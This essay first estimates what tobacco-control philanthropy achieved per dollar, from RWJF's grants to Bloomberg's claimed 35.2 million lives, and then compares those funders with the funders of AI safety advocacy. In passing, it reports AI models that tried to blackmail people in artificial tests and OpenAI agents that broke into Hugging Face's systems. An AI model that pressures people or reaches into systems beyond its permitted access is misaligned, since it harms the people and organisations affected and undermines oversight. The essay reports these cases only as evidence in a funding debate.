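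The figure for 2010 is probably too low for another reason. Chaloupka and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Michael Moore, who compared state death rates and estimated that a 10 percent increase in cigarette taxes would prevent more than 5,000 deaths a year. Inflation-adjusted cigarette taxes more than tripled after the early 1990s, yet in SimSmoke they averted only about 1,000 deaths a year up to 2010. The two estimates can't both be right, and Moore's may be much too high, since many smoking-related diseases take decades to develop. But the gap shows how much the short-term result depends on the method.

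Because the policies overlap, together they should avert slightly fewer deaths than the sum of their separate effects. The figures for 2063 fit this pattern, but the combined total for 2010, 60,451, is about 3,500 higher than the sum. The report does not explain the discrepancy, which is too small to matter beside the other uncertainties.

### From deaths to dollars

The evaluators divided the foundation's $700 million by the years of life that the policies would save. Their result, $29 per year of life, implies about 24 million years saved, or 11.5 years for each of the 2.1 million deaths the policies are expected to prevent. Those deaths include some as late as 2063. If only the deaths averted by 2010 were counted, at the same 11.5 years each, the cost would be about $1,000 per year of life.

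The evaluators of one of RWJF's own projects, a campaign against youth smoking in Tucson, put its cost at $3,789 for each student who quit or never started. That is far higher than the national figure of about $131 per person, which comes from dividing $700 million by the 5.3 million fewer smokers in 2010. The local work in Tucson may have been unusually expensive. But its evaluators compared the results with the cost of the work meant to produce them, whereas the $131 figure compares national results with one funder's grants.

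The cost per death averted varies just as widely. If RWJF gets credit for every death averted, its $700 million comes to about $333 per death averted by 2063, or $11,600 per death averted by 2010. The other rows of this table are illustrations, not estimates of what RWJF achieved.

| Assumption | Cost per death averted by 2010 | Cost per death averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|
| RWJF gets all the credit | $11,600 | $333 |
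| RWJF gets 10 percent | $116,000 | $3,330 |
| RWJF gets 1 percent | $1.16 million | $33,300 |
| Add spending by ASSIST and the American Legacy Foundation | $47,400 | $1,360 |
| Also add ten years of state programmes | $163,000 | $4,700 |
| RWJF gets all the credit, with future deaths discounted | $13,400 | $870 |

The fourth row adds $165 million for ASSIST and $2 billion for Legacy, and divides the total by the same number of deaths. The fifth adds $7 billion for the states, at $700 million a year, close to what they budgeted for 2008. These two rows are somewhat unfair, because much of the extra money paid for advertising and help with quitting, whose effects the model leaves out. The same problem affects RWJF's own $700 million, about 18 percent of which went to helping smokers quit. Removing that share would reduce the $333 to about $273.

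Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. Economists usually do this for money, and many do it for health. The last row uses a rate of 3 percent a year, counted from 2000, roughly the middle of RWJF's spending. For simplicity, it places all the deaths averted by 2010 in 2005 and spreads the rest evenly to 2063. This reduces 2.1 million averted deaths to the equivalent of about 800,000. The model puts more of the averted deaths in later years, so a full calculation would give a somewhat higher cost than $870. Some philosophers object that a life saved in 2060 matters as much as one saved today. A donor who agrees can ignore this row, but should still allow for the risk that a forecast so far ahead is wrong.

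These figures all exclude the extra taxes smokers paid. Governments spent that money on other things, so it isn't a cost in the same sense as a grant, but it was still a burden on people who did not quit, many of them poor.

### How large was RWJF's share?

SimSmoke compares actual events with a world in which no state raised its cigarette tax or tightened its smoking laws for sixteen years. Measuring RWJF's effect would require a comparison with a world that had no RWJF but still had the National Cancer Institute, California's programme, the state lawsuits and governors short of revenue. Many of the same laws would have passed in that world, some later.

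The percentages in the table are easier to interpret as the number of years by which RWJF sped up the laws. In the model, the policies avert an average of about 38,000 deaths a year after 2010, and more towards the end. If every law would have passed anyway, but RWJF's money brought each one forward by a year, then without the foundation the policies would have averted one year's worth fewer deaths by 2063. RWJF could take credit for at least 38,000 averted deaths, nearly 2 percent of the total, at a cost of no more than about $18,000 each. To get credit for 10 percent, it would have had to speed up all the tax increases and smoking bans in the country by roughly three to five years.

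That seems possible for some laws but unlikely for all of them. Smoking was also falling long before RWJF became active, which was only in the last nine years of the period from 1960 to 2000, when cigarette consumption per person halved. Philanthropy Roundtable, which generally admires the foundation's campaign, concedes that the decline has been quite steady since the mid-1960s and that it is unclear what would have happened without RWJF.

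The evaluators also tried a simpler method that did not need a policy model. They estimated that if adults had still smoked at the 1990 rate in 2009, there would have been 11.4 million more adult smokers. They called this an upper bound because it attributes the whole decline to the campaign, whatever the cause. For high school students they used the 1997 rate and found 2.8 million fewer smokers, a fall of 46 percent. They chose 1997 because teenage smoking had risen sharply until then. But RWJF had been working on youth smoking since 1991, so starting from the peak credits the foundation with the fall without counting the rise during its first six years of that work.

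The evaluators also tried to divide the credit in proportion to each funder's spending but could not, which they attributed to "synergies" among the funders. For example, a grant from RWJF might bring in matching funds from a health charity. The evaluators compared dividing the credit to working out how many of a winning football team's points belong to its coach.

The comparison describes the difficulty well, but the foundation could have measured more than it implies. A football club can judge what a coach is worth by looking at how the team did before he arrived and how his previous teams did after he left. The equivalent for RWJF would be to study when coalitions got their money and whether laws followed sooner than in similar states. The evaluators looked for a correlation between grants to state coalitions and state laws. They could not match grants with particular laws, but they found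 that the total number of laws rose with the overall level of funding. This is very weak evidence, because two things that rise over the same period will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

### What the 2013 review found

The most useful outside check is a July 2013 draft review written for the grantmaker that later became Open Philanthropy. The reviewer read the foundation's general histories and at least one evaluation of each major programme, and searched independent histories of the tobacco wars for mentions of philanthropy. The reviewer also wrote to a few public health experts, but none replied.

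The review separates the question of whether RWJF's money caused a policy to pass from the question of whether the policy improved people's health, which the foundation's publications tend to run together. The evaluations were fairly good on the health effects but poor on whether the money caused the policy to pass. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found that they made strong claims about what the grants had achieved but rarely gave evidence for them. Leaders of anti-smoking groups testified that RWJF's support had been indispensable, but many of those groups depended on the foundation, and there was hardly any testimony from the officials and legislators they were trying to influence.

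RWJF's work with doctors and health insurers shows the problem. In 1995 the foundation paid for a survey of more than 400 researchers and health care leaders to find a way of grading insurance plans on how well they helped smokers. The organisation that grades the plans adopted such a measure the following year. RWJF's part in this is easy to trace, but its effect on patients is hard to trace. The share of smokers in the graded plans whose doctors advised them to quit rose only from 61 percent in 1997 to 65 percent in 2002, and doctors had other reasons to give that advice.

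One health care organisation got a better result after installing a system for treating smokers. Nearly 17 percent of its smokers reported quitting in the first sixteen months, compared with 3.7 percent in the sixteen months before. But there was no similar organisation for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the system, or whether patients were simply more willing to say they had quit.

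Independent histories give RWJF little credit. Richard Kluger's long history of the cigarette industry mentions the foundation and its national centre once, in the afterword. Martha Derthick's book on tobacco politics mentions it briefly, among many other groups, and the index of a book on California's tobacco battles, co-written by Stanton Glantz, does not list it at all. Part of the explanation may be that Kluger's book came out in 1997, too early to judge most of the grants, and that historians of politics often overlook funders. Still, if RWJF had been decisive, one would expect at least one of these writers to have noticed.

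The reviewer said that RWJF was central to a movement with large benefits, but that the foundation's own contribution remains "ill-defined". The reviewer recommended studying individual states through local newspapers and interviews with officials. That would still be the best way to find out what RWJF contributed, though many of the people involved have since retired or died.

### The claim of 35.2 million lives

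In June 2025 New Vision reported the Bloomberg Initiative's claim to have saved an estimated 35.2 million lives, but did not say how the figure was calculated. More than two years earlier, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had already thanked Bloomberg for helping to save over 35 million lives. A running count should have grown noticeably by 2025.

The 35.2 million figure probably comes from a series of studies that used a shortened version of SimSmoke to estimate the effect of the MPOWER measures around the world. The first covered 41 countries that had adopted at least one measure at the highest level between 2007 and 2010, and estimated that 7.4 million deaths were averted. The second extended the period to 2014 and estimated 22 million. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that taxes accounted for 7 million of those, smoke-free laws for 5.4 million and health warnings for 4.1 million. A third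 study added 14.6 million for policies adopted between 2014 and 2016. The second and third estimates add up to 36.6 million, which is close enough to suggest that they are the source, perhaps after some countries had dropped out.

These deaths are spread over decades. When the first study appeared in 2013, *New Study Calculates Lives Saved by Strong Tobacco Control Policies* (Myers, 2013) correctly said that the policies "will prevent 7.4 million premature deaths by 2050". But Bloomberg Philanthropies' *By the Numbers* announced that more than 7 million lives "have been saved". Bloomberg Philanthropies staff had worked on the study with researchers at Georgetown University, so they should have known that the figure was a projection.

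*Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* (Lyle and Hendrie, 2024) explains the method and repeats the calculation. The shortened model multiplies the number of smokers in a country by the percentage by which a policy should cut smoking after 40 years, without following people from year to year. It then assumes that smoking would have killed half of those who no longer smoke. For poorer countries, it reduces the result by 35 percent because smokers there have had a lower risk of dying from smoking.

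This shortcut makes it easy to mistake deaths that will be averted later for deaths already averted. Applying it to the 5.3 million fewer American smokers in 2010 would give about 2.7 million deaths averted, but the full model estimated only 60,451 by that date. If deaths in Bloomberg's countries followed the American timetable, only about 1 million of the 35.2 million would have been averted so far. That is a rough guess, since the countries' populations and policies differ, but the number of people already saved must be far below 35 million.

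India has the largest effect on the total. Its new health warnings, which led officials to investigate Bloomberg's grantees, account for 5.7 million deaths averted, a fifth of Lyle and Hendrie's global total. The calculation starts from studies in rich countries suggesting that strong warnings cut smoking by 4 percent in the short term. The model doubles this for the long term, then doubles it again on the assumption that people in poorer countries know less about the dangers. The result is a 16 percent cut among what must be about 110 million smokers. Without the second doubling, India's total would fall by half. Lyle and Hendrie cite other research that linked picture warnings to a fall in adult smoking of between 0.9 and 3 percent, although over a much shorter period than 40 years.

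The count of deaths averted includes some credited to warnings that smokers had not seen. The United States accounts for about 1 million, or 45 percent, of the deaths averted by warnings that countries adopted between 2016 and 2020. The FDA issued a rule requiring these warnings in 2020, but lawsuits kept them off American cigarette packs for years.

Lyle and Hendrie's final estimate is that 28.3 million deaths were averted from 2007 to 2020, plus or minus 50 percent. They left out 22 countries that had reached the highest level on a policy and then fallen below it. This particularly affected taxes, which now account for only 10 percent of the total, while warnings account for 53 percent. These shares mainly reflect how many countries adopted and kept each policy, along with the assumptions about India, so they don't show that warnings do more good than taxes.

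The two researchers reproduced 41 of 56 earlier results exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions. A separate study of 126 countries, which they also cite, provides better support. In that study, each additional policy at the highest level was associated with a fall of 0.94 percentage points in smoking, or about 3 percent of smokers, after allowing for income and region. The model assumes that the average policy eventually cuts smoking by 6.6 percent, and its long-term effects are usually larger than its short-term ones, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent. The policies will probably save many millions of lives.

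It is unclear how many of the averted deaths the Initiative can take credit for. A fifth of them are in rich countries, where it pays for little of the work, and Germany's warnings alone account for 656,000. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which Bloomberg funds, says that its work has helped to save "over 35 million lives" in low- and middle-income countries. These are evidently the same people, and so many organisations could make the same claim that adding up their totals would count the same lives several times.

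Excluding rich countries leaves about 22.6 million deaths averted, at a cost of $71 each if Bloomberg gets all the credit. The cost would be about $710 if it gets 10 percent of the credit and about $7,100 if it gets 1 percent. Adding the Gates Foundation's $498 million raises the $71 figure to about $93. Part of the $1.6 billion was for later years and for the campaign against vaping in the United States, which slightly inflates these costs. But they leave out what governments spend on enforcing the policies, which is likely to be more than either donor gives.

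### Why GiveWell gave no estimate

GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, looked briefly at tobacco control in 2013. Its report, *Tobacco control in low- and middle-income countries*, contains no estimate of the cost per life saved. GiveWell's researchers spoke to two people and did some reading, and wrote that they did not have a good understanding of the likely costs or benefits of any approach a donor might take. Their open questions included what the large sums from Bloomberg and Gates had achieved.

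They could not find an agreed figure for total spending. One estimate of funding for tobacco control in poorer countries in 2008 was no more than $240 million. Another, based on more cautious assumptions, was $42 million in foreign assistance and $37 million from governments. On either estimate, tobacco control received at most about a tenth as much per person affected as malaria, tuberculosis or HIV. They also cited a WHO estimate that carrying out part of the MPOWER package in 23 countries would cost roughly $800 million a year. Bloomberg's total commitments would cover about two years of that.

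GiveWell's refusal to give a number was more informative than the funders' precise figures. The next table shows what the main published estimates count. A team led by Theodore Holford of Yale arrived at the figure of 8 million by comparing actual deaths with those expected if Americans had kept smoking as they did before 1964 (Medical Xpress, 2014).

| Estimate | Deaths averted | What it covers | Does it count future deaths? |
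|---|---|---|---|
| Chaloupka and colleagues | 60,451 | US taxes, settlement price rise and state smoking bans, to 2010 | No |
| Chaloupka and colleagues | 2.1 million | The same policies, to 2063 | Yes, nearly all |
| Holford's team | 8 million | All US tobacco control since 1964 | No |
| First MPOWER study | 7.4 million | Policies adopted in 41 countries, 2007–2010 | Yes, to 2050 |
| Lyle and Hendrie | 28.3 million | Policies adopted in 136 countries, 2007–2020 | Yes |
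| Bloomberg Initiative | 35.2 million | Not stated | Almost certainly |

More than half of the period covered by the 8 million figure had passed before RWJF made its first tobacco grant. Philanthropy Roundtable includes the figure in its account of RWJF's campaign, where readers could easily mistake it for a measure of what the foundation did.

To judge whether the money was well spent, a donor only needs to know whether RWJF's share of the deaths averted was above some minimum. Charity evaluators have often estimated that the best programmes can save a young child from malaria for roughly $5,000. RWJF would match that cost per life if it was responsible for about 7 percent of the 2.1 million deaths averted. The Bloomberg Initiative would need to be responsible for only 1.4 percent of the deaths averted in poorer countries.

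Counting years of life instead of lives makes the test harder to pass. A child saved from malaria may live another 60 years, but the evaluators' figures imply 11.5 years for each smoker. By that measure, RWJF would need about 35 percent of the credit to pass, and the Initiative would need about 7 percent if its smokers gain the same number of years. RWJF probably falls short of 35 percent, given how much others spent and how many states were raising taxes anyway. Seven percent is plausible for Bloomberg because many of the countries he chose had little other money for this work.

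## How do the dominant funders of AI safety advocacy compare?

The 2013 review of RWJF's tobacco grants came from GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's programme for exploring new causes. The programme grew into the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It was renamed Open Philanthropy and then, in November 2025, Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update* (2013). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, wrote the review as a consultant to GiveWell, which lists it among his completed work.

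Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project* explains that GiveWell wanted to check the track record of philanthropy in other fields, as it already did for charity programmes such as those that hand out mosquito nets. The review's purpose was unrelated to AI. Tobacco was an obvious choice because a 2007 book by Joel Fleishman had named RWJF's campaign one of twelve "high-impact" initiatives. Soskis also reviewed health care reform, medical care for homeless people and the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law under which the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons.

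Soskis (2015) observed in *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project* that the more important a law is, the more people work on it, and the harder it becomes to show that any one of them made the difference. The funder, Coefficient Giving, was more hopeful in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, which mentions RWJF's tobacco work as a case of "very long-term, diffuse impact". There is no sign that the review directly influenced its AI grants.

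### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The next table shows what the main funders gave to AI safety, as estimated in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest.

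| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |
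| Total | $554 million | | $1.78 billion | |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its published grants. The bulletin counts 226 of them, but the CEO's letter mentions more than 200 grants for technical research alone, which would leave fewer than 26 for everything else. The published list is probably incomplete, so Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 may have been higher than 72 percent.

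The forecasts for 2026 are even less certain. In March Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By May, in the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its AI staff were predicting about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone. The figure for Longview is its half-year total doubled.

The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI and also makes grants. Tallinn co-founded it, but most of its money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, donated in 2021. The table also leaves out Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. The coalition is more concerned with jobs, education and democracy than with catastrophes.

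RWJF spent about $37 million a year on tobacco. Coefficient Giving's $400 million is roughly six times as much after adjusting for inflation. Coefficient Giving also provides a larger share of its field's funding than RWJF did. American states budgeted about as much for tobacco control in 2008 as RWJF spent in nineteen years, and no government funds AI safety advocacy on that scale.

Researchers can also work for the AI companies, which do a good deal of safety research. Advocacy groups that campaign to regulate those companies can't easily take their money, so they probably depend on philanthropists more than researchers do.

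### How much of it is advocacy?

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its funding for technical safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 amount is 39 percent of the $400 million, and a smaller share of the true total if the published list is incomplete. The rest paid for many kinds of work, including training courses, public data on AI progress and policy research at think tanks such as RAND. Some of it went to advocacy, but the public figures do not show how much.

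Technical research and advocacy also overlap. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, a test of whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. AI developers and government institutes now use it to test models before release. Campaigners can cite the results when they ask for a law, much as the tobacco coalitions cited Chaloupka's estimates of how teenagers respond to cigarette prices.

RWJF's money moved from research towards advocacy within a few years, while Coefficient Giving increased its research spending late, ten years after its first AI grants. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety work more useful, and was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of that work in the meantime. This is a better argument for having several funders than most of those made about tobacco,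 because it comes from the dominant funder's account of its own shortcomings.

### Founding the groups it wants to fund

RWJF created one large advocacy organisation, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, while Coefficient Giving wants to create dozens of organisations. Its staff look for a gap in the field, recruit someone to found a group that would fill it, and help the founder start. The gaps they listed in May 2026 included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking that countries keep an agreement on AI. Another appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, includes a request for policy advocacy in countries the field has neglected.

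Berger argued in his letter that helping to create a group takes far more work at first but can achieve more later, citing examples from the history of philanthropy. His own best example is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Coefficient Giving gave its forerunner $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some people at Stanford. The first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its former fellows work in AI safety and security, though the figure doesn't measure how many would have entered the field anyway.

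Berger also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a donor thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. His staff seem to be moving in that direction. In the recruitment post two months later, the AI teams said they had closed an open call for proposals to spend more time starting their own projects, though they would rather have enough staff to do both.

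Coefficient Giving has too few staff to assess proposals for all the money it has to give, and expected a new employee to direct more than $30 million in the first year. RWJF did not have this problem. When it called for proposals on tobacco, it received several hundred and could afford to fund about 20.

One reader, who sometimes evaluates grants for Tallinn's fund, named five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million and asked why the money had not been given out. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some good groups were looking for other donors and others were in a queue. For an applicant at the back of that queue, the result is much the same as a refusal from RWJF. A second large funder would help even without adding money, because more people would be reading proposals.

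### Election money

The biggest difference in method is that AI safety donors now spend heavily on elections. RWJF could not legally support candidates, and the Bloomberg Initiative forbids its grantees to do so. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races by mid-October 2026. They supported both Democrats and Republicans.

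One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, has a 501(c)(4) organisation and a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Together they had raised $11.7 million, with support from technology workers. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also has a 501(c)(4) partner, but that partner was set up to lobby for laws, not to defeat legislators.

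Some of the donors are AI researchers, including at least one at OpenAI. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund. He told Curi that he began giving after seeing how Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, was spending its money. He did not want politicians to keep quiet about AI for fear of a rich opponent, as he thought many had done over cryptocurrency in 2024.

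The industry's advantage looks much smaller than it was in tobacco. Leading the Future had more than $31 million left at the end of June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because the company's employees revolted. In 1998 the cigarette companies spent $40 million against a single bill, and the health groups could afford almost no response. But the $40 million is money spent, while the $31 million is money in the bank, and the AI figures leave out what the companies spend on lobbying.

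Election spending carries political risks that grants for research or public education do not. Guardrails Alliance opposes some Democrats, and others in the party warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. A campaign that punishes legislators may also need their support later. Leading the Future, which has an obvious interest in the argument, replied to its critics that a federal law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and the McCain tobacco bill failed in 1998 because it could not get them.

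### Subpoenas to small nonprofits

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, a small AI safety group, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Calvin accused the company of intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, said he had received a nearly identical demand. It covered the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

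OpenAI was then in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who owned a competitor. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Calvin thought OpenAI could not believe that people at Encode simply cared about the subject.

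O'Leary's question was fair. STOP asks the same about groups that defend the tobacco industry, and OpenAI had some reason to ask it of an organisation that had taken its opponent's side. But STOP works from public records, and it is harder to see why a company needs a watchdog's messages to lawmakers for a lawsuit against Musk. Encode had also been supporting SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only commented on how the bill fitted with other standards.

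The tobacco companies' lawyers relied mostly on freedom of information requests to government offices. A subpoena goes directly to the group, and it burdens a very small group more than it would a state health department. In a first-person account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a member of Encode's staff called it "the most stressful period of my professional life". Nobody has surveyed AI safety groups, as Bialous and colleagues surveyed the ASSIST managers, to find out whether others became more cautious.

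OpenAI, which sent the subpoenas, is also tied to a funder. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the foundation and the company share all but one of their board members. An advocate who criticises OpenAI may therefore be criticising the foundation expected to be the field's third-largest donor in 2026.

### The charge of a hidden network

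In the autumn of 2026, critics began to target the funders themselves. Many of their attacks were on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Coefficient Giving has long supported it. In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown and described a sprawling network of political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocates.

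Two other attacks came out that September. Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) called an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning part of an orchestrated media strategy, although Goertzel thought the researcher's fears were heartfelt. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the "counter-disinformation" experts whom it accuses of censoring social media. It singled out METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly because its chief executive had argued for open borders.

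The network exists, and much of it is public. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" the field and publishes many of its grants. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined MATS, one of his grantees. But groups that share a funder may well agree because the funder looked for people who already held its views. Shared funding does not show that the groups are insincere, and an opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether METR's tests are good.

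The critics make one good point, that journalists and legislators should not count several groups as independent voices if those groups depend on the same donor. RWJF's overlapping grants to economists and campaigners raised the same problem.

The attacks on AI safety have also come from much more senior officials than those on the tobacco grants, which drew angry letters from a few senators. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric". A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

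While some critics think the advocates want too much, Hauser's *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), in the liberal magazine The American Prospect, questioned whether they believe their own warnings. Hauser argued that if they did, they would give up some of their other political preferences to get protection from AI.

Coefficient Giving provided an example that helps his case. It wrote in 2025 that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures, and that such groups benefit from having donors who are recognisably on the right. That is sensible political advice. But if the danger is as great as the field's richest donor thinks, it is a less convincing reason for that donor to leave these groups to others.

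### Donors who own part of the industry

RWJF wanted Americans to buy fewer cigarettes, and the tobacco control movement treated money from cigarette makers as disqualifying. AI safety has no such rule, and its funders include investors in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Moskovitz invested early, and Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit.

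RWJF also had a financial interest, though a milder one. Its endowment came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, which sold nicotine patches, so a successful campaign against smoking might have helped the company a little. An AI safety donor with AI shares has the opposite problem, since a strict law could reduce the value of those shares.

Giving the shares to charity solves only part of this. The couple can no longer profit from Anthropic's success, but the money available for good causes still depends on its share price. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion when the company listed its shares in November 2026. A new law that cut the share price by a fifth would shrink the pledge to about $90 billion, a loss about 22 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. A donor might honestly conclude that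 the law would do more harm than good, and nobody could tell how much the share price had affected that judgement.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." The article's main example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The worry is reasonable, but the grant shows only that the investigators had a funder with AI wealth behind it, not that they went easy on OpenAI.

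Tallinn is the best evidence that owning shares doesn't make a donor timid. According to the bulletin, his priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, none of which an ordinary investor would want. But his fund gave only about 6 percent of the money in 2025 and is expected to give 2 percent in 2026. Funders with closer ties to the companies are growing fastest.

Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the November valuation, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will not use those shares for lobbying or political giving. The American Legacy Foundation worked under a similar ban on lobbying. Anthropic's founders and employees can still give their own money to advocates, and the company matches some of their charitable gifts.

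These ties are weaker than Philip Morris International's ties to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook, and its founders were interested in AI safety before they held Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation is a closer match because it owns 26 percent of OpenAI, whose products its safety grantees might want to restrict. The tobacco control movement boycotted the Smoke-Free World foundation from its first month. AI safety groups have reason to be more flexible, because they often need a company's cooperation to study its models and many of the people they train go to work at AI companies. But accepting that cooperation makes it harder for them to prove their independence.

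### How certain is the harm?

Nobody on RWJF's board disputed that smoking was already killing people, whereas Coefficient Giving mainly wants to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. Its 2025 article cited AI models that had tried to blackmail people in artificial tests. It also cited a survey in which experts thought that a model as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems could make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in any given year. Models reached some of those abilities within months.

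This is serious evidence that AI systems are becoming capable of harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a real incident. But none of it measures the chance of a catastrophe, and well-informed people's estimates range from negligible to alarming. Berger admits that for years he doubted the work was as important as his colleagues thought, and that AI then progressed faster than he had expected. His change of mind makes the concern more credible, but it is based on the speed of AI progress, which is easier to observe than the danger.

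Critics who think the funders of AI safety advocacy exaggerate the risk have a better case than the cigarette companies did, because they dispute a forecast, whereas the companies denied deaths that doctors had already counted. But smoking killed people one at a time over decades, which gave governments time to correct their mistakes, and waiting for the same standard of proof on AI could mean waiting until the harm is done.

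The remedies for AI risk are also less certain than those for smoking. By 2000 RWJF had enough evidence to limit its coalitions to a few policies. Berger says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its money among projects that would help in many possible futures. In this respect AI safety is more like childhood obesity, which RWJF took up next.

The funders' aims also differ. Tobacco campaigners would be happy if nobody ever smoked again, but Coefficient Giving wants AI companies to become safer, not to disappear. It also funds scientific and technological progress and expects enormous benefits from AI. The dispute over vaping is a closer comparison than the one over cigarettes, because it also divided people who agreed about the main danger but disagreed about how much of a useful product to give up.

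### If the main donor lost interest

About four-fifths of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from Good Ventures, so a large part of AI safety funding depends on one couple. RWJF at least had a board and a permanent endowment, and it withdrew from tobacco control in stages over several years. The effective altruism movement lost one of its main financial backers without such warning in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

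Coefficient Giving says it wants other donors to fund AI safety too. In 2025 it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It advises more than 20 other donors who give large amounts to AI safety. Many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give one more. In July 2026 Berger said he did not expect Coefficient Giving "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth of philanthropy. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, by contrast, moved from one dominant funder, RWJF, to another, Bloomberg.

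A new donor who asks Coefficient Giving for a list of good projects may just add money to the projects Coefficient Giving already favors, without judging them independently.

The new donors may also protect the field from a loss of funding less than they appear to, because so many of them hold AI shares. If those shares crashed, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and their employees would all have less to give at the same time. The field would then need a donor whose wealth comes from another source, as Bloomberg's comes from selling financial data. Much of the expected money has not yet arrived, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

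### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about varied donors is the easiest to apply to AI safety, and Coefficient Giving is already acting on it. RWJF's coalitions needed other donors mainly to pay for lobbying. Other donors also let an AI policy group show a suspicious legislator that no single billionaire controls it.

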